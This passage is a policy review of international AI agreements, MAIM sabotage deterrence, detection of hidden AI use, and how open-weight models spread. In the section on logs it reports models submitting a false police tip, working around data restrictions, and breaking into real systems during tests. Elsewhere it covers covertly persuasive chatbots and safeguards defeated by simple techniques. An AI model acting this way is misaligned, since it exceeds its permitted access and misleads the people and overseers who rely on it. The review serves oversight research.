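Others doubt that the treaty would affect both sides equally. The American security think tank NIPP argues that China is behind in the most advanced models and in hardware, so it gains if everyone else slows down while it tries to catch up. NIPP compares this with Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles. Scher and colleagues accept that their draft gives up the American lead, but they consider a race more dangerous and estimate that the lead was only about six months.

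The draft also sets harsh terms for leaving. A member must give twelve months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to Protective Actions after it leaves. Scher and colleagues found little precedent for such terms and acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the NPT. They suggest that a future treaty could add stronger guarantees, such as switches that let the United States and China permanently shut down each other's chips.

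### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang expect rivals to threaten each other's AI projects with or without a treaty, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. A state with sole control of superintelligence might be able to disarm its rivals, and a state that lost control of it might destroy them. Either prospect would give rivals a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded. If every government expected sabotage, none would try to build superintelligence alone.

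The sabotage could begin with covert interference in a training run and escalate to open cyberattacks and then physical attacks on data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, explain that states could make such a standoff less dangerous by discussing what they regard as intolerable, agreeing on steps of escalation, letting each other see more of their projects, and avoiding fortifying data centres in ways that look threatening.

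Critics of MAIM object that nobody knows where the red line is. Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where a nuclear attack is a clear signal to respond. The clearest line MAIM's proponents have offered is fully automated AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors without human help. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this line comes too late, since superintelligence might follow before anyone could react. The line is also easy to approach gradually. AI could do slightly more of the research each month, and no single month's increase would give a rival a good reason to attack. States could watch for this more easily if they could inspect each other's projects. But MAIM relies on threats of sabotage to win that access, and a state can hardly make such threats credible without already knowing what is happening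 inside its rival's project.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, the step from automated research to superintelligence takes months or years. They also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. The comparison only partly supports Hendrycks and Khoja's argument, because everyone would notice a national blackout, while a government watching a foreign AI project might be unsure whether anything had happened.

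It is also doubtful that sabotage would deter anyone. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, observed that a state which halts its programme loses about as much as one whose rival destroys it. The state might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage, which is Iklé's "heads you lose, tails we're even" again. Sabotage may not even destroy the programme, since developers can restart a damaged training run from a saved copy. MIRI notes that Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In war games MIRI describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other and both carried on at a slower pace. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, adds that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

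Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground easily, that most AI companies have poor security, and that a state which defends its projects heavily has less to spend on research. They also think MAIM would be useful even if it only slowed a determined rival or steered it towards less dangerous methods. This aim is more modest and more plausible than preventing superintelligence. MIRI would set the red line earlier, at activities that are easier to see, such as making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which would make MAIM much like the draft treaty.

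The standoff could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. Rehman and colleagues feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's progress and misreading it. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if projects became resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests that a state that feared for its sovereignty might even risk nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja think these dangers come from the race itself, and that agreed steps and regular talks would reduce them. The argument also depends on how governments see the stakes. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* gives MAIM's first premise only about a 70% chance of being true, and that premise depends on how seriously China comes to take the prospect of a decisive advantage.

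Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive too gradually and unevenly to give the United States or China sudden dominance. He proposes that the two countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and that each hide, disperse and harden its facilities so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise want to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Such measures might make a crisis safer, but they conflict with verification, because hiding chips from an enemy also keeps inspectors from counting them.

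### Nuclear and biological parallels

The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but the logic is different. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a state deciding whether to launch a nuclear first strike. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the enemy, D the damage if the enemy survives to retaliate, and I the up-front cost of acting. The strike is worthwhile only if the prize is worth more than

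[I + (1 − π) × D] ÷ π.

If I is 1 and D is 100, the prize must be worth 102 when the strike has an even chance of success, and 910 when the chance is one in ten. A reliable ability to retaliate therefore makes waiting safe. Waiting is dangerous in the paper's model of an AI race because the winner dominates everyone else, and if the winner loses control of its AI, the state that waited is ruined too.

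This may overstate the difference, because it assumes that superintelligence would make the loser's nuclear weapons useless. IAPS thinks that a state could isolate its nuclear command systems from cyberattack, and that attempts to disable its missiles by other means would probably leave dozens of warheads intact. Hendrycks and Khoja consider the comparison irrelevant because MAIM relies on stopping a project early, not on retaliating afterwards. They instead compare MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme, although Iran, unlike China, had no nuclear weapons to respond with.

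AI most resembles nuclear technology in the training of very large models. Training requires scarce equipment from a few suppliers and takes place at large sites that satellites can find and missiles can hit, so other states can withhold the equipment or destroy the sites. Once a model exists, AI starts to resemble biology. The model's weights are as easy to copy as a culture of bacteria, and a hospital or a weapons programme can use the same model. An embargo does not remove weights that a state already has, and there may be no site whose destruction would stop their use.

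The draft treaty's ban on research has the same weakness. MIRI cites an early study of recent advances in AI methods, which found that researchers had developed and tested about two-thirds of them with less computing power than 16 H100 chips provide. A state could do such work in an ordinary office, and the first solid evidence of it might come from a defector, as it did with the Soviet biological weapons programme.

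## How well can hidden AI use be detected?

Inspectors, promises and penalties all depend on someone noticing when a party breaks a rule. Armies reveal little about how well they could detect hidden AI use, but schools, journals and employers have been trying to do so since OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Some run classifiers, programs that estimate from the content of a text or image whether AI produced it. Others look for marks the model's developer put in the output, either a hidden watermark or a signed record attached to the file. Companies that provide AI models, and employers whose staff use them, can also search their own logs.

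### Classifiers of text and images

Text classifiers look for stylistic patterns more common in AI writing than in human writing, such as words that are easy to predict from the ones before them. Image classifiers look for similar regularities in pixels, but resizing or compressing an image can obscure them. Classifiers don't require cooperation from the writer or the AI company, so a teacher can use one to check a suspicious essay without anyone's help.

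A detector's score can be hard to interpret. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) discusses an instructor whose detector returns "98% AI-generated". That might be the probability that AI wrote the essay, the probability that the student used AI at some point, or the share of the text that resembles AI writing. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) notes that a single score does not distinguish a student who asked a chatbot to polish a finished essay from one who had it write the whole thing, and many rules allow the first but forbid the second.

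The best recent measurement comes from university admissions. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026) examined 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy between 2020 and 2025. Each applicant wrote five essays and signed a statement that they had received no prohibited help, which from 2023 explicitly included AI. The study counted an essay only if GPTZero, a commercial detector, classed it with high confidence as primarily AI-written. GPTZero flagged almost no essays in the three admissions cycles before applicants could have made much use of ChatGPT, but in 2025 it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants.

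The early essays are a good test of false accusations, because their authors almost certainly wrote them without a chatbot. The number of AI-written essays the detector missed is unknown. Companies usually tune detectors to avoid accusing honest writers, which lets more AI text through, so Isley and colleagues think 56% is probably an underestimate.

Other detectors do much worse. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared several on human-written academic texts from 2018 to 2022, and the share wrongly flagged ranged from under 1% to nearly 100%, depending on the detector. A school that buys a detector without testing it on its own students' writing therefore has little idea how often it will flag honest work.

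The errors can also fall mainly on particular groups. In 2023, Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 English-test essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-written, but only 11.6% after ChatGPT had enriched their vocabulary. *Who Wrote This?* cautions that these results may not hold for current systems, and Isley and colleagues found no sign that GPTZero wrongly flagged international applicants more often than others. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) raises a similar concern about autistic writers, but its experiment used a detector from 2019.

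Accuracy also depends on the length of the text, and most detectors struggle with essays that a person and an AI model wrote together, according to *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026). This kind of joint writing is probably becoming the norm.

People are worse at detecting AI writing than the best software. Isley and colleagues asked five admissions officers to rate up to 100 essays on how likely they were to be AI-written. GPTZero had classified about half of the essays as AI-written. Given one AI-written essay and one human essay, the officers would have rated the AI-written one as more suspicious about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the essays they thought were probably AI-written, GPTZero classified about a third as human.

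The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for quality and GPTZero's classification. The admissions office had no procedure for investigating AI use, so an honest applicant who wrote like a chatbot could lose marks without hearing of the suspicion or having a chance to answer it.

### How often an accusation is right

Even a good detector can produce mostly false accusations if few people are breaking the rule. Let b be the share of texts that AI wrote, d the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of human texts that it wrongly flags. The share of accusations that are correct is

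d × b ÷ [d × b + f × (1 − b)].

The table applies this to 10,000 texts and a detector that catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones.

| Share of texts that AI wrote | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Accusations that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 50 | 99% |
| 10% | 900 | 90 | 91% |
| 1% | 90 | 99 | 48% |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 8% |

The detector is the same in every row. Nine in ten of its accusations are right when 10% of the texts are AI-written, but slightly more than half are wrong when only 1% of the texts are. For 95% of its accusations to be right at that 1% share, the detector could wrongly flag only about one human-written text in 2,100. Suspicion based on reading alone is far less reliable. If the admissions officers kept their hit and error rates in a pool where 10% of the essays were AI-written, about four in five of their suspicions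 would be wrong.

Repeated testing raises the chance that a detector will wrongly flag an honest person's work. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of human-written essays and its errors are independent, an applicant who submits five essays written without AI has a 4.9% chance of having at least one flagged.

A second test can help a lot, but only if it makes different mistakes from the first. If one text in a hundred is AI-written, two independent detectors with the accuracy shown in the table would be right about 99% of the time when both flagged a text. Detectors that rely on similar features of style are not independent. In Liang and colleagues' test, all seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, all seven would have agreed on only about three. A draft history or a conversation with the student is better corroboration than another detector.

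The same arithmetic applies to agreements between states. If nearly every party complies, most alarms from an imperfect detector will be false, so a government that acts on every alarm will mostly accuse states that complied. False alarms also make cooperation harder to sustain, as in the repeated game described earlier. Alarms are most reliable where violations are common, as they were among the 2025 applicants.

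### Estimating use without accusing anyone

Detectors are much better at measuring how common AI writing is than at identifying who used AI, because a total can be corrected for known error rates. If the detector in the table flags 5% of a journal's papers, the true share is about (5 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or 4.5%, but the editors still cannot be sure which papers those are.

Researchers can estimate how common AI use is across many texts without a detector for individual ones. Kobak and colleagues, in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (2025), searched more than 15 million biomedical abstracts for words that suddenly became more common after ChatGPT appeared. They estimated that authors had used a language model on at least 13.5% of abstracts from 2024. Researchers cannot use this method to determine whether a particular author used one. In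 November 2025, the detection company Pangram estimated that AI had written about 21% of the peer reviews submitted to ICLR, a large AI conference.

Surveys give another estimate, but they depend on people admitting what they did. In a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in 47 countries by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, 57% of employees said they had hidden their use of AI at work and presented its output as their own. A survey of college applicants cited by Isley and colleagues found that 30% had used AI to help write their personal essays, and 6% had used it to produce a final draft. That 6% is far below the share that GPTZero flagged in the master's programme. The two groups differ, but part of the gap may be because people are reluctant to admit AI use even in a survey.

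Outsiders monitoring an international agreement might therefore be able to show that a forbidden kind of public text had become widespread in a country without being able to prove any single violation. That could justify a complaint or a demand for explanation, but it would be weak grounds for penalizing anyone in particular. The method also needs a large sample of published output, which secret uses do not provide.

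### Watermarks and signed records

A developer can watermark its model's writing to make it easier to recognise. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from several options with different probabilities. The developer uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to decide which options count as matches, and makes the model slightly more likely to choose those. The text reads like ordinary prose, but anyone with the key can count the matches and check whether there are more than chance would produce.

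Every's *Claude's Text Watermarking, Explained* (2026) illustrates this with a paragraph of 55 words, eight of which could each be swapped for a similar word. In the watermarked version, seven of the eight match the key, compared with four in ordinary writing. If each of the eight words has an even chance of matching in unmarked text, the probability of seven or more matches is 9 in 256. The next table extends the example to longer texts with the same proportions. The developer's real settings are secret and may differ.

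| Length in words | Replaceable words | Matches | Chance of as many in unmarked text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 8 | 7 | 1 in 28 |
| 150 | 22 | 19 | 1 in 2,300 |
| 550 | 80 | 70 | Less than 1 in 100 billion |

A watermark in a long text can be far stronger evidence of AI use than a classifier's score, and it does not depend on whether the writer's style resembles a chatbot's. In a short text, it is weak evidence. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that watermarks are also weak in factual passages, because the model has almost no choice of words when, for example, it names Newton's most famous book.

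Google has watermarked text from its Gemini models since 2024, and Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would watermark text from its new Claude models worldwide. The mark survives copying and light editing, according to *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide* (Stanciuc, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) summarises critics' objection that changing a model's word choices must make its writing worse, and a reply from Kalina Bontcheva, who co-chaired the drafting of the EU's code on marking. She said that quality suffers only in very short texts, and that the threshold, set after discussion with major providers, is 200 tokens, or about 150 words.

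Watermarks still don't show who broke which rule. Claude's mark carries no identifying information, so nobody can trace it to a person, an organisation or a conversation. Southern (2026) points out in *Anthropic To Mark Claude Text & Files Under EU AI Act Code* that the mark can also appear on human writing that Claude has edited. A student who wrote an essay and asked Claude to correct it could therefore end up with marked text. Classifiers may likewise fail to distinguish AI help from AI authorship.

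Watermarking also depends on the developer both to mark the text and to let others check for the mark. When Southern wrote on 11 August, Anthropic had not yet published its detection tools. Each developer has its own key, so someone who finds no mark in an essay learns only that it shows no sign of the models they could check. The essay may still have been written by a model whose developer doesn't mark text, or by one running on the writer's own computer.

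Developers can attach a provenance record to images and other files. The record states where a file came from, and its digital signature can reveal tampering. The most widely used standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). Adobe, the BBC and several camera makers have adopted it, so a photograph can also carry evidence that a camera took it. But the record is not part of the picture itself, and software that saves a new copy may drop it. A missing record is not evidence of AI use as long as most genuine pictures also lack one.

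### Logs and the delay in reading them

A provider's logs can show what a user asked for, what the model answered and what it did on other computers. They can link an act to an account, which classifiers and watermarks cannot do. An employer may have similar records for work accounts and devices, though not for an employee's own phone. Logs help only if whoever holds them checks them, recognises what they find and is willing to tell others.

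On 18 July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model submitted the site's form, indicating that it might have information about a case. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found it in the records of the site, which had marked it as spam and never forwarded it to them.

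An ordinary filter protected the police without having to detect whether a person or a machine had written the tip. Only Anthropic had the evidence that the tip came from Claude. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes this kind of behaviour and others, such as working around restrictions on data, and concludes that the cases so far had minimal real-world impact.

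Another case shows how much work it can take to search logs. In July Anthropic disclosed that Claude had broken into real computer systems three times during security tests that Claude had been told were simulations. The company had found these incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a group of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, about 2% of the total. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this larger search found no other incident as serious.

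These results are encouraging, but they come from a company that wanted to find its own mistakes, had complete records and chose to publish. Even there, one incident went unnoticed for about seven months. A government trying to hide forbidden use would have strong reasons not to search, and could keep the logs from everyone else. In the repeated game, a delay this long might be enough to make cheating worthwhile.

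### A chatbot that argued in secret

Providers might sometimes want to hide what their own AI is doing. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot service to test what would happen if a company secretly told its chatbot to influence users. Registered voters from three American states used the service for four weeks, and the researchers then randomly divided 3,160 of them into three groups for another eight weeks.

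One group received a chatbot with hidden instructions to argue against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone. The instructions were to raise the subject only where it fitted naturally, such as in conversations about money or work. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot. At the end, each person in one of these two groups also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

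The secret campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 from the open argument. These were equivalent to shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about a monthly payment of $1,500. The chatbot had few chances to argue its case. It mentioned basic income in only 3.4% of conversations in the secret group, and 40% of that group never encountered the subject, even though the researchers added features to steer everyone towards economic topics.

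Users in the secret group rated the chatbot 0.13 points higher on a five-point scale for "trying to persuade" them, and 0.12 points higher for seeming biased. They were also slightly less willing to keep using it. But differences this small are visible only when many people's answers are averaged and compared with those of a group using an unmodified chatbot. The participants also knew that they were in a study and might encounter persuasive information, so ordinary users might notice less.

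An outside auditor would have a better chance of detecting covert persuasion than any single user. Velez and colleagues point out that the persuasion has to appear in what the chatbot says, so auditors could ask it the same questions over time and check whether its answers become more political. If 3.4% of conversations mentioned basic income, a random sample of 87 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that did. Questions about the economy would probably reveal it faster. The auditor would still have to show that the mention came from an instruction rather than being the model's usual answer, and would need some assurance that the provider gave auditors the same chatbot as everyone else.

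The experiment therefore offers some hope for rules on covert influence by widely used chatbots, because the more forcefully a provider pushes, the easier it is to catch. This holds only for forbidden uses that have to reach the public, unlike, for example, an intelligence agency's use of AI to analyse intercepted messages.

### Limiting volume instead of identifying AI

Organisations that cannot reliably recognise AI use can make rules that do not depend on recognising it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before or alongside formal publication, limited each submitter to two papers a month. This came after monthly submissions rose from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, when they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that there used to be a practical limit to how fast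 anyone could write independent papers, and that AI has put that limit in doubt. ArXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool and calls the cap a "stopgap" while it works out better practices.

A moderator can enforce the cap by counting, with no risk of mistaking a person for a machine. But the cap treats prolific human authors and people posting machine-made papers alike. Avasthi (2026) objects that the server now limits the size of the scientific record according to how much time its volunteers have, and that even rejected papers count towards the limit. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, not to all its authors, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects members of large collaborations to take turns submitting.

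ArXiv also punishes a visible effect of careless AI use. In May 2026 it announced a one-year ban for authors when it finds "incontrovertible evidence" of unchecked AI errors, such as references to papers that do not exist. Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) quotes doubts about whether anyone can police this at scale. Moderators can at least look up a reference to see whether it exists, and authors are responsible for their references even if AI wrote them. ChatAI cites a study in *The Lancet* that found invented references in one biomedical paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in the first weeks of 2026. But far more papers than that are written with AI, so the ban affects only careless authors.

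Both rules resemble Vaynman and Volpe's suggestion that states should regulate behaviour where they cannot distinguish technologies. The rules can limit some of the damage from hidden AI use, but they don't help someone who objects to AI writing as such.

### Labelling laws

Governments have begun to require labels so that readers don't have to guess whether content is AI-generated. Under Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since 2 August 2026, providers must mark their systems' output in a form that machines can recognise. Deployers, the organisations that use the systems, must label deepfakes and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, and people must be told when they are talking to an AI system (IDPC, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). The law exempts text that a person has reviewed and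 for which somebody takes editorial responsibility. It does not require students or employees to disclose that they used a chatbot.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, models launched before 2 August had longer to comply with the EU's marking duties, and the company was using this transition period to add marks to its older models. The period appears to have ended on 2 December 2026, when BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* reported that the duties had begun.

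A voluntary code of practice explains how to comply with Article 50. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to CADE's *EU transparency code for AI-generated content signed by 190 signatories*. The European Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* explains that enforcement for signatories will focus on whether they follow the code. Regulators can fine a company that breaks Article 50 up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The duties are too new to tell whether regulators will impose such fines, or on whom.

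China's rules are older and go further. Since 1 September 2025, providers have had to add visible labels to AI-generated content that might mislead people, and hidden labels to file metadata. Platforms must check for those hidden labels when users upload content. If they find none but detect other traces of AI, they must tell readers that they suspect the content is AI-generated. The rules also forbid removing or falsifying labels. China's internet regulator has since announced penalties against accounts that posted unlabelled AI content.

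Placing duties on platforms gives the authorities a few large companies to supervise instead of millions of users. It also makes platforms rely on classifiers for all unmarked content, with the errors described above. Both the EU and Chinese systems work best on companies that operate openly and have something to lose. Someone who intends to deceive will look for tools that leave no mark, but the systems can make honest AI use easier to recognise, so that people have to guess about fewer texts.

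### Evidence that would settle more

The most useful test of classifiers would measure errors on new human writing. Researchers now rely on texts from before ChatGPT because they can be confident people wrote them, but those texts become less representative every year, especially if people pick up phrases from the chatbots they use. A better test would have people of varied backgrounds write under supervision, both alone and with AI help, and report error rates separately for each group. Individual accusations would be much safer with a detector that wrongly flagged fewer than one text in 2,000 across all groups and maintained that rate as new models appeared.

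To evaluate watermarks, independent researchers would need access to the detection tools. They would have to measure how often marks survive ordinary editing and how much of the AI text in circulation is marked, since the quality of the watermarks hardly matters if most text carries none. For logs, the key measure is the time between an incident and its discovery by someone outside the company. Outsiders could test this by planting harmless violations, or by secretly changing a chatbot's instructions with the provider's permission, and timing how long auditors take to find them.

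If detectors flag a smaller share of essays over time, applicants may be obeying the rules, or AI text may have become harder to detect. Anonymous surveys could help distinguish the two, because applicants who had stopped using AI would also stop reporting it.

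## How far has capable AI spread beyond control?

Logs and watermarks depend on the company that runs a model. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone can run the model without that company, and the best downloadable models are now only months behind the best closed ones. The argument that access is already too wide for any agreement on AI to work is largely right about models that are already public, but weaker for models that nobody has built yet.

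### What a developer gives up by publishing

A company that keeps its model's weights private can make users open accounts, record what they do, ban those who misuse the model, improve its safeguards and withdraw it. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, warned in July 2026 that publishing the weights permanently removes these controls. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that people can copy the model to unmonitored private computers and remove safeguards that the developer trained into it, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests.

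Some leading open models were released with weak safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested a model that the Chinese company Z.ai had released in August. Simple techniques defeated its safeguards in 64–100% of simulated attacks, but never defeated those of protected Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but government testers at AISI have had similar results with another Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. It refused none of the hacking tasks in *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

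Z.ai treated GLM-5.3 as unusually risky. It held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It also added safeguards to screen requests and monitor the model's work. Z.ai then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. Critics told the reporters Baptista and Chen that such safeguards are harder to enforce once other people can download and alter the model.

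Publishing weights also has benefits. A hospital can run an open model without sending patients' data to a provider, and researchers can study how the model works. Z.ai argued that small security teams and developers of free software need advanced defensive tools as much as large companies do. The US government considered a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

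### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each leading open model on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

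Open models are further behind in cybersecurity. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) placed GLM-5.3 between the best closed models of March and April, though *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) cautions that some of the scores come from only a few tests. In July AISI estimated that open models were four to seven months behind, down from six to ten during most of 2025. In December it found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, at attacking three simulated company networks, although neither model completed the attack on the hardest network.

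The measured gap also depends on whether developers could have seen the test questions. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail closed ones by four to six months when the questions are public, but by eight to ten when they are secret. Developers may have tuned their models to the public tests, deliberately or not. When the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own office, the best closed models did fairly well at coding and data analysis, while the open ones struggled even with well-defined tasks. The estimate of three months is therefore probably too low for practical work.

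But a gap in a particular skill can close quickly. In July the British and American governments tested how well Moonshot's earlier model, Kimi K3, could develop cyberattacks. It scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). Three months later Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, which it made by training K3 further. AISI used different tests in December, so the results don't show exactly how much the model had improved. But they suggest that a company can add a dangerous skill without a new training run large enough to cross a compute threshold.

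### What it takes to run one

Someone who has a large model's weights still needs enough chips to run it quickly. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Compressed to four bits each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it would take 19 of them to hold the whole model. MIRI's draft treaty would allow only 16 outside a monitored facility. GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, would need 160 gigabytes in the same format and could run on three or four H100s.

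Memory limits who can run large models less than these numbers suggest. A program called Colibrì ran a 1.5-terabyte model, though slowly, on a machine with only 25 gigabytes of working memory (Ferreira, 2026, *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*). A cap on chips would therefore limit how fast someone could run a large model and how many copies they could run at once, but it would not prevent them from running one.

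Smaller models can run on a single gaming card, which shops sell for about $2,000, while a data centre chip costs $25,000 or more. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models that could run on such a card matched the leading closed models from 6 to 12 months earlier. If that still holds, models running on a gaming card will match the best closed models of April 2026 by April 2027 at the latest. The real delay may be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to tune small models to particular benchmarks.

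Many people who use large open models rent time on someone else's chips. The companies that host the models can keep accounts and logs, as the developers of closed models do, so governments could still supervise this use. Download counts would be a poor measure of the remaining use, because a person may download a model and never run it, or pass it on to thousands of others.

The price of a given ability is also falling quickly. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) found that the cost of reaching a fixed score on tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and software engineering fell five- to tenfold a year. Martin (2026) reported in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* that each successful attack by Kimi K3.1 Pro in AISI's December tests cost about $42. At Thompson's rates, the same attack would cost $4 to $8 a year later and less than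 $2 after two years. The newest abilities do not get cheaper in the same way, because much of the recent progress on difficult tests has come from models that cost more to run.

### Learning from another model's answers

Distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, can help a developer catch up. Suppose a company puts a million hard problems to a leading chatbot and trains its own model to reproduce the solutions. The new model can pick up much of the chatbot's skill without the company seeing the chatbot's weights or repeating the research behind it. Developers routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Disputes arise when they distill a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of use.

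In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said it had built classifiers to recognise such traffic and tightened its checks on some kinds of account. In June, researchers suggested that Z.ai might have distilled GLM-5.2 from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, according to a summary of Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Distillation is hard to prove from the finished model, because models that learned from similar data may also give similar answers.

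A question sent to an AI model to help train a rival looks like any other customer's question, so the provider can detect the purpose only from the pattern of many requests. Providers can limit how much each customer uses, check who their customers are, and hide the model's intermediate reasoning, which is especially useful as training data, but each of these measures also inconveniences honest users.

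Keeping a model away from the public should be more effective, but it did not hold competitors back for long in the case of Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability. Anthropic announced it in April 2026 and gave only selected organisations access. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 came close to it within about five months. According to Axios, Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise in controlled environments, so it may have needed little or no training on Mythos Preview's answers. Stopping distillation altogether would probably slow the spread of such abilities without preventing it.

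Distillation also complicates compute thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of data. If 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on all of them would take

6 × 10¹¹ × (1.6 × 10¹⁰) ≈ 10²² FLOP.

That is a thousandth of 10²⁵ FLOP. The company would need a basic model to start from, but it could download one. A regulator who counted only the company's own operations would miss the far larger number used to train the model that supplied the answers.

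### How a compute threshold wears away

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, and gives its developer extra duties. California's law on frontier models, in force since January 2026, applies above 10²⁶. These numbers stay the same while developers find ways to get more from each operation. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor r each year, a model that takes C operations today will take

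C ÷ rᵗ

after t years. The estimate behind MIRI's draft treaty was a threefold fall each year. Epoch AI now puts it at about sixfold. The table follows a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The last column gives the number of chips needed to train it in 30 days at the sixfold rate, if each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second.

| Years later | FLOP needed, threefold fall | FLOP needed, sixfold fall | Chips needed, sixfold fall |
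|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁵ | 10²⁵ | 9,600 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,600 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 × 10²³ | 270 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²³ | 4.6 × 10²² | 45 |

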